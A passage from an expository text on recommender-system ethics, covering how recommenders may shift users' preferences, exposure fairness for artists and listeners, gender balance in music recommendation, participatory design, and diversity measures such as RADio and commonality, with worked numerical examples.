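Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users because they could check the estimates against true preferences only in simulation. Each user's taste was represented as a direction on a circle, and most users started near 130 degrees. Users gradually adopted preferences that suited the feed they expected to get. They also chose more predictably when their preferences lay in two regions of the circle, so a recommender benefited from having users there.

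The table gives the value of the items users chose, judged by three sets of preferences. The first two systems had no penalty.

| Preferences used as the standard | Short-sighted | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the user had at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those the user started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those formed under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
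| **Published total** | **9.69** | **6.33** | **16.05** |

The unpenalised reinforcement learning system's total score was 35% worse than the short-sighted system's, which was 40% worse than the penalised system's. But it had the highest engagement of the three (the first row), so a platform that looked only at engagement would have released it. It drew users into one of the profitable regions, while random recommendations let most of them drift towards the other.

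These percentages make the penalised system look better than it is, because Carroll and colleagues trained it to maximise the same total they used to judge it. They describe its loss of engagement as slight, but its engagement was about 30% lower than the unpenalised version's, which few companies would consider a small loss. Measured against initial preferences, the penalised system's $D$ is negative (5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93), so the items its users chose would have pleased them more under their initial preferences.

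The results above assume perfect knowledge of how users' preferences change. When Carroll and colleagues used the learned model instead, they still ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one, but they overestimated the unpenalised system's score. They estimated a total of 7.17 for an unpenalised system trained on simulated choices, when the true figure was 3.36. For the penalised system, they estimated 15.15, and the true figure was 15.52. A designer could therefore use such a model to compare two candidates, but could easily approve a harmful one by relying on a minimum estimated score.

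The test was also favourable because Carroll and colleagues chose a setting that rewarded manipulation, and half of the training data came from a system that usually recommended at random. A platform that has never shown anything like a random feed would have to extrapolate much further.

### Initial preferences or random recommendations?

Carroll and colleagues used two baselines to judge whether a preference shift is safe. The first, which they call very crude, is the user's initial preferences, and any departure from them is suspect. The second is how the user's preferences would change under random recommendations, which they call natural preference shifts.

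The two baselines disagree about some ordinary cases. Uxía is again the Galician speaker whose music service rarely suggests songs in her language.

| Case | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by random recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| A child outgrows nursery songs, as she would have under any feed | Suspect | Safe |
| A listener comes to love opera through a well-chosen sequence | Suspect | Suspect |
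| A man joins with a gambling habit, and the feed sustains it | Safe | Suspect, if a random feed would let it fade |
| Uxía loses interest in Galician songs, which make up 1% of the catalogue | Suspect | Safe, if a random feed would have the same effect |

Neither baseline is neutral. Using initial preferences favours whatever someone liked on the day they joined, perhaps after years on other platforms. Random recommendations still depend on what is in the catalogue. If someone uploads a million machine-made tracks, the "natural" development of everyone's taste changes overnight, although no listener has changed. A random feed is also not much like having no recommender, since people without one hear music from friends, radio and their own searches. Carroll and colleagues' ideal baseline was a user who could see all the content and fully control how their preferences developed, but nobody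 can collect data from such a person, so they used random lists.

Carroll and colleagues (2024) found further problems with both. A system that serves initial preferences may lock them in, as when a therapy chatbot encourages unhealthy habits of thought that its user would later have questioned. It may also still change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that judged everything by his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable. Judging by his natural development gives the same result, because without the assistant he would have kept the ambition.

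The 2024 paper compares eight objectives, including these two. Each either allowed undesirable influence or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable course. One reason is that preference data don't contain enough information to show whether influence is desirable. In one example, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist, after which he welcomes conspiracy videos. The same data could also describe a different situation in which the influence seems desirable. A designer therefore can't derive the right baseline from preference data, however good the data are.

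Carroll and colleagues treat a suspect shift as a reason to investigate, and they accept that their baselines will flag some harmless changes. This works when a person reviews the result, but once $D$ is part of the training objective, the software avoids the change without anyone checking whether the listener would have been glad to discover opera.

Ashton and Franklin object to penalising changes that users welcome. They suggest showing people what the system has inferred about them, such as a fondness for 1970s musicals, and asking whether that fits. The answers would also help to test the system's estimate, and click records alone aren't enough to do that.

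### Users who resist

Carroll and colleagues' simulated users had to pick something from every list. Real people can ignore a feed, and some do so deliberately. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) modelled a person who consumes less content because they know it influences them. Their *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) added friends to the model.

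In the second model, a user's opinion is a number between −1 and 1. Clicking on a post pulls the opinion towards the post. When the user doesn't click, only their original opinion and their friends' opinions pull on it. A resisting user checks how far their opinion has moved and, if it has moved too far, cuts their chance of clicking by a fixed factor.

Suppose everyone starts with an opinion of 0 and the feed always shows posts at 1. After a click, a person's new opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion (0.5), their friends' opinions (0.3) and the post (0.2). People who click on everything settle where $x = 0.3x + 0.2$, which is about 0.29. A lone resister among them eventually stops clicking. The weights on the original opinion and on friends then rise to 0.625 and 0.375, and the resister settles at 0.375 × 0.29, or about 0.11. Resisting removes nearly two-thirds of the drift,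 and the rest comes through friends who still click.

The resister gives up recommendations altogether, because in this model the chance of clicking can fall but never recovers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the person values the content compared with keeping their opinion. With the numbers above and one point of enjoyment per click, resistance is better in the long run under Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's formula only if enjoyment gets less than about 15% of the weight. They tested the model with mathematics and simulations, not with data from real users. The model also assumes that people know what they originally thought and notice when their opinion has moved, which Ruth did not do during her weekend of clips.

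Resistance makes preference changes harder to predict. If a person stops clicking on a topic because they object to the pressure, a model trained on clicks may treat this as a loss of interest, even though the person still likes the topic. Carroll and colleagues note that a designer could add a "none of these" option to every simulated list. The model could then record a refusal, but not the reason for it.

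### Use on real platforms

Apparently no platform has reported using the penalty on its own users. It is also unclear how much manipulation there is to prevent. In the Cambridge talk *User Manipulation in Recommender Systems*, Carroll (2023) treated as open whether recommendations are enough to manipulate people and whether real systems act on the incentive to do so. The field experiments on music and politics described earlier found influence, but they did not test whether a system had learned to change people because doing so helped it meet its objective.

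A platform could start by testing the forecast without using it to train anything. It could predict how a new ranking will change people's choices, release the ranking to a small random group, and offer that group and a control group the same short list of items before and after the release. Kanwal and Tran suggest this kind of comparison, based on choices in a fixed situation, when nobody can observe the preferences themselves. They also argue that the requirements should grow with a system's influence, so a shop that recommends printer ink would face far lighter requirements than a video feed watched for three hours a day.

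## What does fairness require, and towards whom?

The tests for preference change consider one person at a time. Fairness concerns how a recommender treats people compared with one another, so a system can be unfair without changing anyone's tastes. Burke (2017), in *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation*, divides the subject by who has a claim to fair treatment:

- **Users.** A job site should recommend jobs of similar rank and salary to men and women with similar qualifications.
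- **Providers.** Kiva, a site whose members make interest-free loans to small businesses around the world, might want to spread the money fairly across its local partners, even if lenders favour some over others. The lenders are in effect donors, so Burke sees no question of fairness to them.
- **Both.** A rental site should show minority tenants properties like those it shows white tenants, and refer good tenants to minority landlords as often as to white ones.

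The job site can't meet its obligation just by ignoring gender. If men are more hopeful about highly paid jobs and click on them more, a system that learns from clicks will show them more of those jobs, even if it has no record of anyone's gender. Some people prefer a lower salary with a shorter commute, so following personal taste may not produce equal outcomes. Burke concludes that the site has to choose salary as an outcome to control.

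Providers also can't ask to be recommended. A small firm must wait until a suitable candidate visits the site, and if that happens once a month, the system has to identify that visit as a chance to recommend the firm.

### Why minority tastes get worse recommendations

Fairness to users often means equal recommendation quality, where the system serves each group equally well on average. If $q(u)$ measures the quality of user $u$'s recommendations, such as the share of suggested songs they enjoy, the condition for groups $G$ and $H$ is

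$$
\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{u \in G} q(u) = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{u \in H} q(u)
$$

*Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues, 2023) notes that very active users tend to get more accurate recommendations because the system has more data about them. But people with minority tastes can get worse recommendations even when the system has as much data about them as about anyone else. *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) explains this with a model of a system designed only to give each person what they want.

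Suppose 10% of a music service's listeners want songs in Galician and the other 90% want songs in Spanish. The service has a noisy reading of each person's taste. Readings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, around an average of 0 for the Galician group and 1 for the Spanish group. When a reading falls halfway between the averages, the best guess is Spanish, because nine in ten listeners want that. The service makes the fewest mistakes if it recommends Galician songs only when the reading is below about −0.05. It then serves 98% of the Spanish group correctly but only 46% of the Galician group, and Galician songs get 6% of recommendations although 10% of listeners want them.

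Noise doesn't always work against a minority. Haupt shows that if minority tastes are easier to read than majority ones, minority content can get up to twice its share of the audience. Haupt also states that minority content can never exceed its audience share when the errors are symmetric between the groups. That holds when the errors follow a bell curve, but not in general. If a yes-or-no signal is right 95% of the time for both groups, 68% of the people it marks as Galician fans really are, so the service should act on the signal. Galician songs then get 14% of recommendations, which is more than their audience share.

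Recommenders built on language models can also change their recommendations based on what users reveal about themselves. *FairEval* (2025) compared the lists that two chatbots, both since superseded, gave with and without personal details in the request. ChatGPT's music lists changed most when the request mentioned religion. Their similarity to the list given without personal details fell as low as 0.23, compared with 0.62 for gender. A different list isn't necessarily worse, since someone who mentions their religion may want devotional music. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) therefore takes a more useful approach, scoring both how fair the lists are and how well they suit listeners, with and without gender, age and country in the prompt.

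### Exposure

For providers, the scarce good is exposure. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, measure it by giving each position a weight that represents the share of users who look there. A standard choice is

$$
v(\text{rank}) = \frac{1}{\log_2(1+\text{rank})}
$$

which gives 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.50 for third and 0.43 for fourth. These weights are only an approximation. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) cites evidence that visually striking items draw more attention than their rank predicts.

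Singh and Joachims offer three fairness conditions. The simplest gives each group equal average exposure and ignores relevance. Another requires each group's average click rate to be in proportion to its average relevance. The condition used in the example below requires the same of exposure, so that each group's average exposure is in proportion to its average relevance:

$$
\frac{\text{Exposure}(A)}{\text{Relevance}(A)} = \frac{\text{Exposure}(B)}{\text{Relevance}(B)}
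$$

Here relevance is the share of users who would find an item suitable. Take four songs, two from each group, in order of relevance.

| Rank | Song | Relevance | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 2 | A2 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 3 | B1 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 4 | B2 | 0.76 | 0.43 |

Group A's average relevance is 5% higher than group B's (0.81 versus 0.77), but its average exposure is 75% higher (0.815 versus 0.465).

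In music, lost attention usually means lost income. Streaming accounts for 69% of recorded-music revenue, according to *New methods to compensate artists in music streaming platforms* (2025). *Monotonicity in streaming problems* (2026) lists payment in proportion to total streams among the most common methods platforms use.

### Correcting the ranking, and what it costs

The service can satisfy the condition only by mixing different orders of these four songs. It could show A1, B1, A2, B2 to 57% of users and B1, A1, B2, A2 to the other 43%. Average exposure would then be 0.657 for group A and 0.624 for group B, which matches the 5% gap in relevance. For longer lists, Singh and Joachims use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the probability of each song appearing in each position. They suggest fixing the order for each person so that repeating a search doesn't reshuffle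 the list.

Users lose a little because the most relevant song no longer always comes first. Multiplying each song's relevance by its position weight and adding the results gives 2.042 for the original order and 2.032 for the mixture, a loss of 0.5%. Showing each order to half the users would give the two groups exactly equal exposure, with a loss of 0.6%. In Singh and Joachims' own example, with six job applicants, equal exposure for men and women makes the ranking about 0.4% less useful to employers.

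Users lose little only because the groups are so similar in relevance. If group B's songs had relevance 0.03 and 0.01, equal exposure would still require the even split, and users would lose about 20% of the list's value. Exposure could not be proportional to relevance, because group A would be about 40 times as relevant as group B, but the top two places get only 1.75 times the attention of the bottom two. Adding other songs to the list can solve this by creating lower places for group B.

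### Popularity bias

Popularity bias is a recommender's tendency to favour items that are already popular, often more than users' habits would justify. A hit is a safe guess when the system has little data about a user, and each new play makes it look safer. *Unfair Exposure of Artists in Music Recommendation* (2020) treats this bias as unfair to less popular artists, who lose exposure because they had less before.

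Popularity bias can harm listeners too. *Analyzing Item Popularity Bias of Music Recommender Systems* (Lesota, Melchiorre and colleagues, 2021) found that most of the recommenders it tested on Last.fm records intensified popularity bias for women. The algorithms that amplified popularity less were not necessarily less accurate, which suggests that a service can sometimes reduce the bias without losing accuracy.

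Deldjoo and colleagues warn against treating every such bias as unfair. A song may get many recommendations because many people would enjoy it, and whether that wrongs other musicians depends on what the service owes them.

### Gender imbalance in music

In *Break the Loop*, Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021) added artists' genders to Last.fm listening records and trained a widely used collaborative filter on them. In the newer of their two datasets, women made up 25.4% of recommended artists, almost exactly their share of what users had already played. But women were ranked much lower than men. On average, the first man appeared 0.6 places below the top of the list and the first woman 6.8 places below.

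Some of the difference reflects the shortage of women in the data, since random lists put the first woman 3.3 places down on average. Listeners who play almost only men may explain some of the rest, because their lists push the average much further down.

The researchers then simulated the feedback loop. Each simulated user played all ten recommended artists, the system retrained on the results, and the cycle ran 20 times. To correct the imbalance, they moved every male artist down a fixed number of places before showing the list. A penalty of seven places raised women's share of recommendations by almost two percentage points and reduced ranking accuracy by 4.9% on average. A penalty of 20 places raised the share by more than six percentage points and reduced accuracy by 15%. The system needed fewer corrections over time because it was retraining on listening that already included more women.

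Real listeners don't play everything a service suggests, so *It's Not You, It's Me* (Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer, 2024) tested four kinds of simulated listener, including some who stopped partway down the list and some who were also 10% more likely to play music by men. The re-ranking method affected women's exposure much more than the kind of listener did. But a 10% preference is mild, and the researchers say they still need to test stronger ones.

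They also found that simply moving the first woman to the top of each list improved women's overall exposure more than a more sophisticated algorithm that checked every position for statistically significant under-representation. However, exposure was more unequal among women than among men, so a rise in women's total share might mostly benefit a few stars. The sophisticated algorithm did better on this, closing the gap in inequality between women and men.

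The best evidence from real listeners is a field study on Spotify, which Ferraro and colleagues cite. Epps-Darling and colleagues reported in 2020 that when recommendations included more tracks by women, people later chose more songs by women themselves. A fairness correction can therefore shift preferences too, so the tests of endorsement, process and outcome also apply to it.

### What artists and listeners think

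For *What is fair?*, Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021) interviewed nine musicians, seven of them men, who had started their careers in Spain, Uruguay or Cuba. They report that all nine wanted platforms to promote women until listening was balanced by gender, and to recommend music that is less popular. The musicians opposed steering listeners towards particular genres. They disagreed about whether artists with more songs should get more recommendations, with three in favour, four against and two undecided. The agreement on gender may be weaker than reported, because the paper's tally of comments lists no comment on gender balance from one of the nine.

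Musicians in the Netherlands were more divided. For *Amplifying Artists' Voices*, Dinnissen and Bauer (2023) held 14 interviews with 17 artists. In seven interviews the artists wanted platforms to promote women and non-binary musicians, in five they opposed selecting music by gender, and in two they were undecided. One supporter argued that girls are less likely to take up music if they rarely see artists like themselves. One undecided woman objected that "women are not some kind of helpless children".

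Neither sample is large enough to represent musicians in general, but the Dutch interviews show that a platform can't appeal to a consensus among artists.

Holm and Sørensen, in *Perceptions of Fairness in Music Streaming*, draw on interviews with 36 European listeners, many of whom were worried about money. Several suspected that record labels pay for recommendations and wanted platforms to label paid promotion. *Recommender systems, representativeness, and online music* (2025), a study of Italian listeners, found that few knew women are under-represented in recommendations. A platform that waits for listeners to complain may therefore never hear about the problem.

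### Equal exposure or exposure by merit?

Artists and listeners have reason to want different rules. *A Methodology for Ethics-by-Design AI Systems* (2020) sets out their interests for an independent music platform: artists want the same chance of recommendation whatever their popularity, and listeners want music that suits their tastes. The artists' aim favours equal exposure, while the listeners' aim favours merit, which *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) describes as giving an item the exposure it "deserves" for its relevance.

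Supporters of allocating exposure by merit argue that a jazz fan gains nothing from a metal track, even if the band has been unlucky. Those who favor equal exposure reply that a new artist has had no chance to show how relevant their music is, and that a two-point difference in predicted relevance between two songs may be a prediction error. A third rule, maxmin fairness, ensures that the worst-off item gets a fair share. *Interpolating Item and User Fairness in Multi-Sided Recommendations* (2023) treats it as one of many rules that a platform could adopt.

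Allocating exposure by merit is also only as fair as the score used to measure merit. Singh and Joachims concede that the small gap between men's and women's scores in their job example might come from 3% of employers being biased against women. Giving exposure in proportion to relevance would stop the ranking from magnifying that gap but would not remove it.

Designers can remove some of the bias in relevance scores by dividing clicks by exposure. Suppose 1,000 people are shown a list of songs, and all of them look at the first song but only about 431 look at the fourth. If the first song gets 80 clicks and the fourth gets 40, then 8% of the people who saw the first song clicked on it, compared with 9.3% for the fourth. This adjustment corrects for position, but not for prejudice in the people clicking. Designers then have to decide which preferences count towards merit. They should exclude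 an employer's reluctance to interview women, but should probably include a listener's fondness for women's voices.

### Which groups count?

Researchers usually compare groups by gender, age or ethnicity, but some group users by how active they are or how mainstream their taste is. These choices often depend on what data exist. The 2024 gender study had records for 436,789 solo artists, of whom 950 were non-binary, too few for the researchers to draw conclusions about them. It left out bands. Utrecht University's *Music recommendation algorithms are unfair to female artists* calls the lack of data beyond two genders a "massive obstacle". Inferring gender from recordings isn't easy either. One of the Dutch musicians pointed out that in metal you can't always tell a singer's gender from their voice.

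Deldjoo and colleagues reviewed 157 papers on fair recommendation and found that most never made clear what moral claim they were addressing or who was making it. Most of the papers were technical, and many of these proposed an algorithm to improve a fairness score without examining whether the score measured anything people were owed. Deldjoo and colleagues say, for example, that many papers show no sign that anyone outside computer science is debating whether it is fair to recommend niche films.

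The 2024 gender study illustrates the problem, although it is more careful than most. It states that it makes no claim about what the balance between men and women should be. But one of its main measures treats 50% of exposure for each gender as fair, in data where women are about 22% of artists. That target would give the average woman about 3.6 times as much exposure as the average man. Singh and Joachims' version of equality compares average exposure per artist, so it would give women about 22% of the total.

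Either figure could be right. Several of the musicians pointed out that half the world's population are women, and a higher target might draw more women into music. The lower figure treats each working artist alike. A platform has to decide which of these reasons matters more before its engineers can write a rule, and it can't use a fairness score to decide.

The same issue arises in a scheme that Burke suggests for protecting minority providers. Each provider would get a budget of artificial money to bid for recommendations, with half the total going to the protected group. If 10 of 100 providers are in that group, the two groups have equal budgets, but each member of the protected group can spend nine times as much as each other provider.

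### Why the aims conflict

In the four-song example, reasonable aims quickly conflict. The table is based on the assumption that a user clicks on a song if they look at it and find it relevant.

| Rule | Group A's exposure relative to B's | Group A's clicks relative to B's | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by relevance | 1.75 | 1.85 | None |
| Exposure in proportion to relevance | 1.05 | 1.11 | 0.5% |
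| Equal exposure | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.6% |

Exposure can be both equal and proportional to relevance only if the groups are equally relevant. The merit rule also counts relevance twice, because a more relevant song gets more exposure and then more clicks from the people who see it. Group A is 5% more relevant but gets 11% more clicks. Someone who thinks clicks, and therefore income, should be proportional to relevance should prefer equal exposure, at least in this example.

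Fairness to groups can also be unfair to individuals. The 57–43 mixture satisfies the merit condition for the groups, but A2 gets less exposure than B1 (0.47 against 0.79) even though it is more relevant (0.80 against 0.78). Singh and Joachims' method can fix this by treating every song as its own group. Users' loss then rises from 0.5% to 0.8%, and the groups' exposures remain in proportion to their relevance.

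Other conflicts remain no matter how the service shuffles the list. In the Galician example, the service can change only the reading at which it switches from Galician songs to Spanish ones, and each aim requires a different switching point.

| Aim | Galician fans served correctly | Spanish fans served correctly | All listeners served correctly | Galician songs' share of recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
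| Serve as many listeners as possible | 46% | 98% | 93% | 6% |
| Match songs' share to their audience | 61% | 96% | 92% | 10% |
| Serve both groups equally well | 84% | 84% | 84% | 23% |

Matching the audience share helps many Galician fans and lowers overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. Giving both groups of listeners equally good recommendations lowers accuracy more, and it shifts the unfairness from listeners to musicians. Those who sing in Spanish would get 77% of recommendations although 90% of listeners want their songs.

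More accurate readings would ease the conflict. If the service halved its measurement error, it could serve 98% of both groups correctly, compared with 99% of all listeners if it ignored equality. But to halve the error, it would have to learn more about each listener, which some may not want.

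## What do inclusivity and cultural diversity require?

A fairness rule divides exposure among groups that somebody has already chosen. Inclusivity concerns who makes that choice and others like it. Cultural diversity concerns which languages, stories and points of view people encounter across a whole society. A platform can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a design team from thirty countries might still build a feed full of American pop, while a single editor might put together a varied playlist.

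### Leavy's four principles

In *Inclusive Ethical Design for Recommender Systems*, Leavy (2022) proposes four principles that draw on feminist and anti-racist theory and argues that current practice leaves adolescents out of all four.

The first requirement is to include diverse perspectives among designers, because their assumptions end up in what they build. Leavy cites the AI Now Institute, a research group, as saying that AI systems are most likely to capture the values of straight, white, college-educated men at a few large technology companies. A company can respond by hiring more women or people from ethnic minorities, but it can't include the perspectives of fourteen-year-olds this way.

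The second is reflexivity, or recognising that a system which represents the world also changes it. Suppose a video app finds that thirteen-year-old girls watch slightly more make-up videos than boys, and so shows the girls many more. The girls learn from their feeds what girls are supposed to like, and the next batch of data confirms the pattern. Leavy suggests choosing training data so that the system doesn't learn old injustices. Researchers have studied how social media affects teenage girls, but Leavy says they haven't fully examined how recommenders shape teenagers' ideas about things like gender.

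The third requirement is to understand the assumptions built into a system. A music database reflects assumptions about gender if it allows only two, and about geography if it files Malian blues and Javanese gamelan together as "world music". Adolescents create much of what other adolescents watch, so a recommender sorts their accounts of themselves and shows them to peers who are still forming their views.

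The fourth is to include marginalised groups in the design process. Methods for doing this exist, but they are generally designed for adults. Teenagers supply a platform with videos but have no say in who sees those videos or who profits from them.

Leavy's short position paper argues that adolescents have no way to take part in design, but it includes no interviews, so it doesn't show what they would ask for. They would probably disagree with each other, as the Dutch musicians did about gender. Legal protection for minors limits what a platform may do to teenagers but gives them no influence over the ranking.

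### Participation and power

*WeBuildAI* (2019) describes one of the better-documented participatory projects, though it concerned food rather than culture. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that passes surplus food from shops to charities. They built a recommender to help decide which charity gets each donation, and donors, volunteers, charities and staff all took part in designing it.

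Participants compared pairs of possible recipients and said which should get the food. The software used these answers to build a model of each person's judgement, which that person could check and compare with rules they had written themselves. For each new donation, every model ranks the charities. The system combines the rankings by a Borda count, in which a charity earns more points the higher each model ranks it. It then recommends the charities with the most points.

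The participants therefore decided how much poverty, access to food, travel time and the date of a charity's last donation should count in the ranking formula. They also decided how much weight to give each group's votes, and gave the most to the non-profit's staff. When the researchers ran the system on past donations, it favoured poorer areas with worse access to food more than the staff had, without lengthening the journeys.

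This would be harder for a video platform. The non-profit had no advertisers, and everyone involved broadly agreed that the food should go to people who needed it. On a platform, the formula participants prefer might cost the company a lot of money, and the company could decline to use it.

The main objection to participation as it usually happens is that the people consulted have no assurance that anyone will act on what they say. Sherry Arnstein, an American policy analyst, argued in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) that this makes consultation alone a form of tokenism. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", where a company uses consultation to make a system look legitimate. No platform had to act on what the musicians asked for when they were interviewed about fairness.

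Consultation can help even when participants have no power over the design. A designer may not know that listeners suspect record labels of paying for recommendations, and may be glad to fix how recommendations are labelled once told. Consultation is much less likely to help when participants want something the company doesn't. A rough way to check whether participants had power is to compare the value model before and after the consultation. If twenty teenagers say they hate autoplay, and a year later no weight, default or launch decision has changed, they had no power over the design. Giving them power would mean something like a vote on certain weights, or a right to delay a feature until the company has answered their objections in public.

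### Exposure diversity

A newspaper can publish every point of view on its website and still show each reader only one. Media scholars therefore distinguish the diversity of what is available from the diversity of what people encounter, which they call exposure diversity. In *Exposure diversity as a design principle for recommender systems* (2018), Helberger, Karppinen and D'Acunto proposed it as a goal for recommenders.

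Engineers already had measures of diversity, but most record only how much the items in a list differ from one another. A list with a football result, a soup recipe and a celebrity divorce scores well, though an editor worried about an election might not consider it diverse at all. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) calls this descriptive diversity and contrasts it with normative diversity, which serves a social goal such as including more voices in public debate.

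To measure normative diversity, a designer first has to say what the news is for. Helberger, a scholar of media law, describes four models of democracy, and the news has a different purpose in each. The table applies the models to invented coverage of a port strike. The targets come from *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2024).

| Model | How it would treat the strike | Difference between readers' feeds | Emotional tone | Mix of viewpoints |
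|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Show it to readers who follow labour news | High | No target | No target |
| Participatory | Show it to everyone, at a reading level that suits them | Low | Medium | In proportion to their share of coverage |
| Deliberative | Give the union and the employer equal space, calmly | Low | Low | Equal |
| Critical | Lead with dockers whom reporters rarely quote | No target | High | Rarer views get more space |

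Vrijenhoek and colleagues leave the models unranked and say each news organisation should choose one based on its own norms and values. A public broadcaster with a duty to inform everyone might choose the participatory model, while a campaigning magazine might choose the critical one. The same feed could then meet the broadcaster's goals but not the magazine's.

### How RADio compares a list with a reference

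An earlier paper, *Recommenders with a mission* (2020), derived five measures from these models. RADio puts them on a common scale and accounts for rank. Each measure compares the content of the recommendations with a reference distribution.

- **Calibration** compares the topics and reading difficulty of recommended articles with those in the user's history.
- **Fragmentation** compares the news stories recommended to one user with those recommended to another.
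- **Activation** compares how emotional the recommended articles are with how emotional the available articles are.
- **Representation** does the same for political viewpoints.
- **Alternative voices** does the same for people from minority and majority groups.

Write $P$ for the reference distribution and $Q$ for the distribution in the recommended list, where higher places count for more. The main version of the measure is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

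$$
D(P,Q)=\sqrt{H\!\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right)-\frac{H(P)+H(Q)}{2}}, \qquad H(P)=-\sum_x P(x)\log_2 P(x)
$$

$H$ is entropy, which is higher when a distribution is more evenly spread. The score is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

Suppose 60% of the available political articles mention the government and the other 40% mention the opposition. A recommender lists three government articles followed by two opposition ones. If every position counts equally, the list is also 60–40, so the score is 0. RADio weights first place 1, second 1/2, third 1/3 and so on, because readers often stop near the top. With those weights, government articles make up 80% of the list and the score rises to 0.19. If the two opposition articles come first, they make up 66% of the list and the score is 0.22.

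The scores are nearly the same, although the lists lean in opposite directions. A newsroom following the critical model, which gives rarer views more space, would want the second list but couldn't use the score to tell the two apart. It could instead use its target, such as a 40–60 split, as the reference and aim for a distance of zero.

*Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) points out that the scores are also not good or bad in themselves. *D-RDW* (2025) describes a news recommender built to meet chosen diversity targets, where a large divergence is the aim. The articles in its dataset mention some political parties more often than others, so a recommender that copied the dataset would copy the imbalance.

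RADio depends on software that labels thousands of articles, and some of the labels are crude. To find minority voices, Vrijenhoek and colleagues looked for people named in the articles who had no Wikipedia page. A Black senator therefore counts as a majority voice, while a white businessman without a page counts as a minority one. For viewpoints, they counted mentions of political actors, so an article attacking a party counts the same as one praising it. A newsroom could keep the formula and use better labels, but until it does, a good score may be weak evidence of diversity.

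### Commonality

Four of RADio's five measures score each user separately, and averaging those scores can hide people who see nothing of a particular culture. In *Commonality in Recommender Systems*, Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) propose a measure of whether a whole population becomes familiar with chosen kinds of work.

The idea comes from public broadcasting. Organisations like the BBC have traditionally tried to reach everyone with a wide range of programmes, so that citizens share some culture. Ferraro and colleagues cite the cultural theorist Stuart Hall, who argued that the quality of life of ethnic minorities depends on the whole society knowing more about their experience. On this view, a service should recommend Black British films to a wider audience than the Black British viewers who already like them.

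Human editors first choose the categories, such as films by women or music from West Africa. The editors answer to a "value community", a group of people who know and care about a kind of work and argue about what belongs in it. The measure then estimates each user's familiarity with a category, meaning the share of its works that the user is likely to reach before they stop scrolling. For a long list, this comes to

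$$
F_u=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\gamma^{\,r_u(i)-1}, \qquad C=\prod_{u}F_u
$$

Here $n$ is the number of works in the category, $r_u(i)$ is the position of work $i$ in user $u$'s list, and $\gamma$ is the chance that a user who has seen one item goes on to the next. Commonality, $C$, is the product of all users' familiarity.

Take a category of two films, five users, and $\gamma = 0.8$.

| What the service does | Familiarity of users 1–4 | Familiarity of user 5 | Average | Commonality |
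|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the films 3rd and 5th for everyone | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.040 |
| Puts them 1st and 2nd for four users, 20th and 21st for the fifth | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.009 |
| Puts them 1st and 2nd for four users and leaves them out for the fifth | 0.90 | 0 | 0.72 | 0 |

Commonality ranks the service that reaches all five users above those that neglect the fifth, even though four of its users see less of the films. The average gives the opposite ranking.

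One neglected user lowers the score less when a service has more users. If each service has 1,000 users and the second buries the films for one of them, it scores much higher than the first. It falls behind only when it buries them for about 13% of users. But leaving the films out entirely for one person still gives a score of zero, even with a million users. That seems too strict, since that person may have asked never to see films of that kind.

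Ferraro and colleagues tested the commonality measure on data about films, music and books, using categories such as women directors, independent publishers and artists from outside the West. Commonality had almost no relation to how well film and book recommenders matched users' tastes, but music recommenders that matched tastes better also tended to have higher commonality. When the researchers mixed works from the chosen categories into personalised film lists, commonality rose and the match with users' tastes declined gradually, so a service could choose how much of one to give up for the other.

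In these tests the researchers picked the categories, so nobody yet knows which ones editors and their communities would choose. The measure also assumes that everyone starts with the same knowledge of a category and that seeing a film in a list makes someone familiar with it. Someone who scrolls past a Senegalese film every evening for a year has learned that it exists, but that is much less than the understanding between citizens that Ferraro and colleagues hope for.

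### Local music on streaming services

Streaming doesn't appear to have spread the same few American and British hits everywhere, though many people expected it to. In *Cultural Divergence in Popular Music* (2021), Bello and Garcia analysed Spotify's charts in 39 countries from 2017 to 2020 and found that the variety of songs increased and countries' charts became less alike. Page and Dalla Riva, in *"Glocalisation" of Music Streaming within and across Europe* (2023), found that domestic artists had taken a growing share of the biggest hits in several European countries over the previous decade.

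Charts record what people played but not why. Local hits may have come from radio, friends or the artists' own promotion, and recommenders could have been working against them. In *Oh, Behave!* (2024), Lesota, Geiger and colleagues tested recommenders directly by simulating the feedback loop between recommendations and listening, using Last.fm records. Most of the systems recommended less and less music by artists from the listener's own country. Listeners in countries with little music in the data, such as Finland, lost the most in the long run.

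These results can both be right. Real listeners also hear local music on the radio and through people they know, and simulated listeners lack these influences. Charts cover only the most popular songs, so Finnish rap could do well on them while Finnish folk singers disappear from everyone's recommendations. A strong showing by national artists also doesn't guarantee that smaller languages within the country are represented. Spanish artists could fill Spain's top ten without one song in Galician.

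### Quotas and prominence rules

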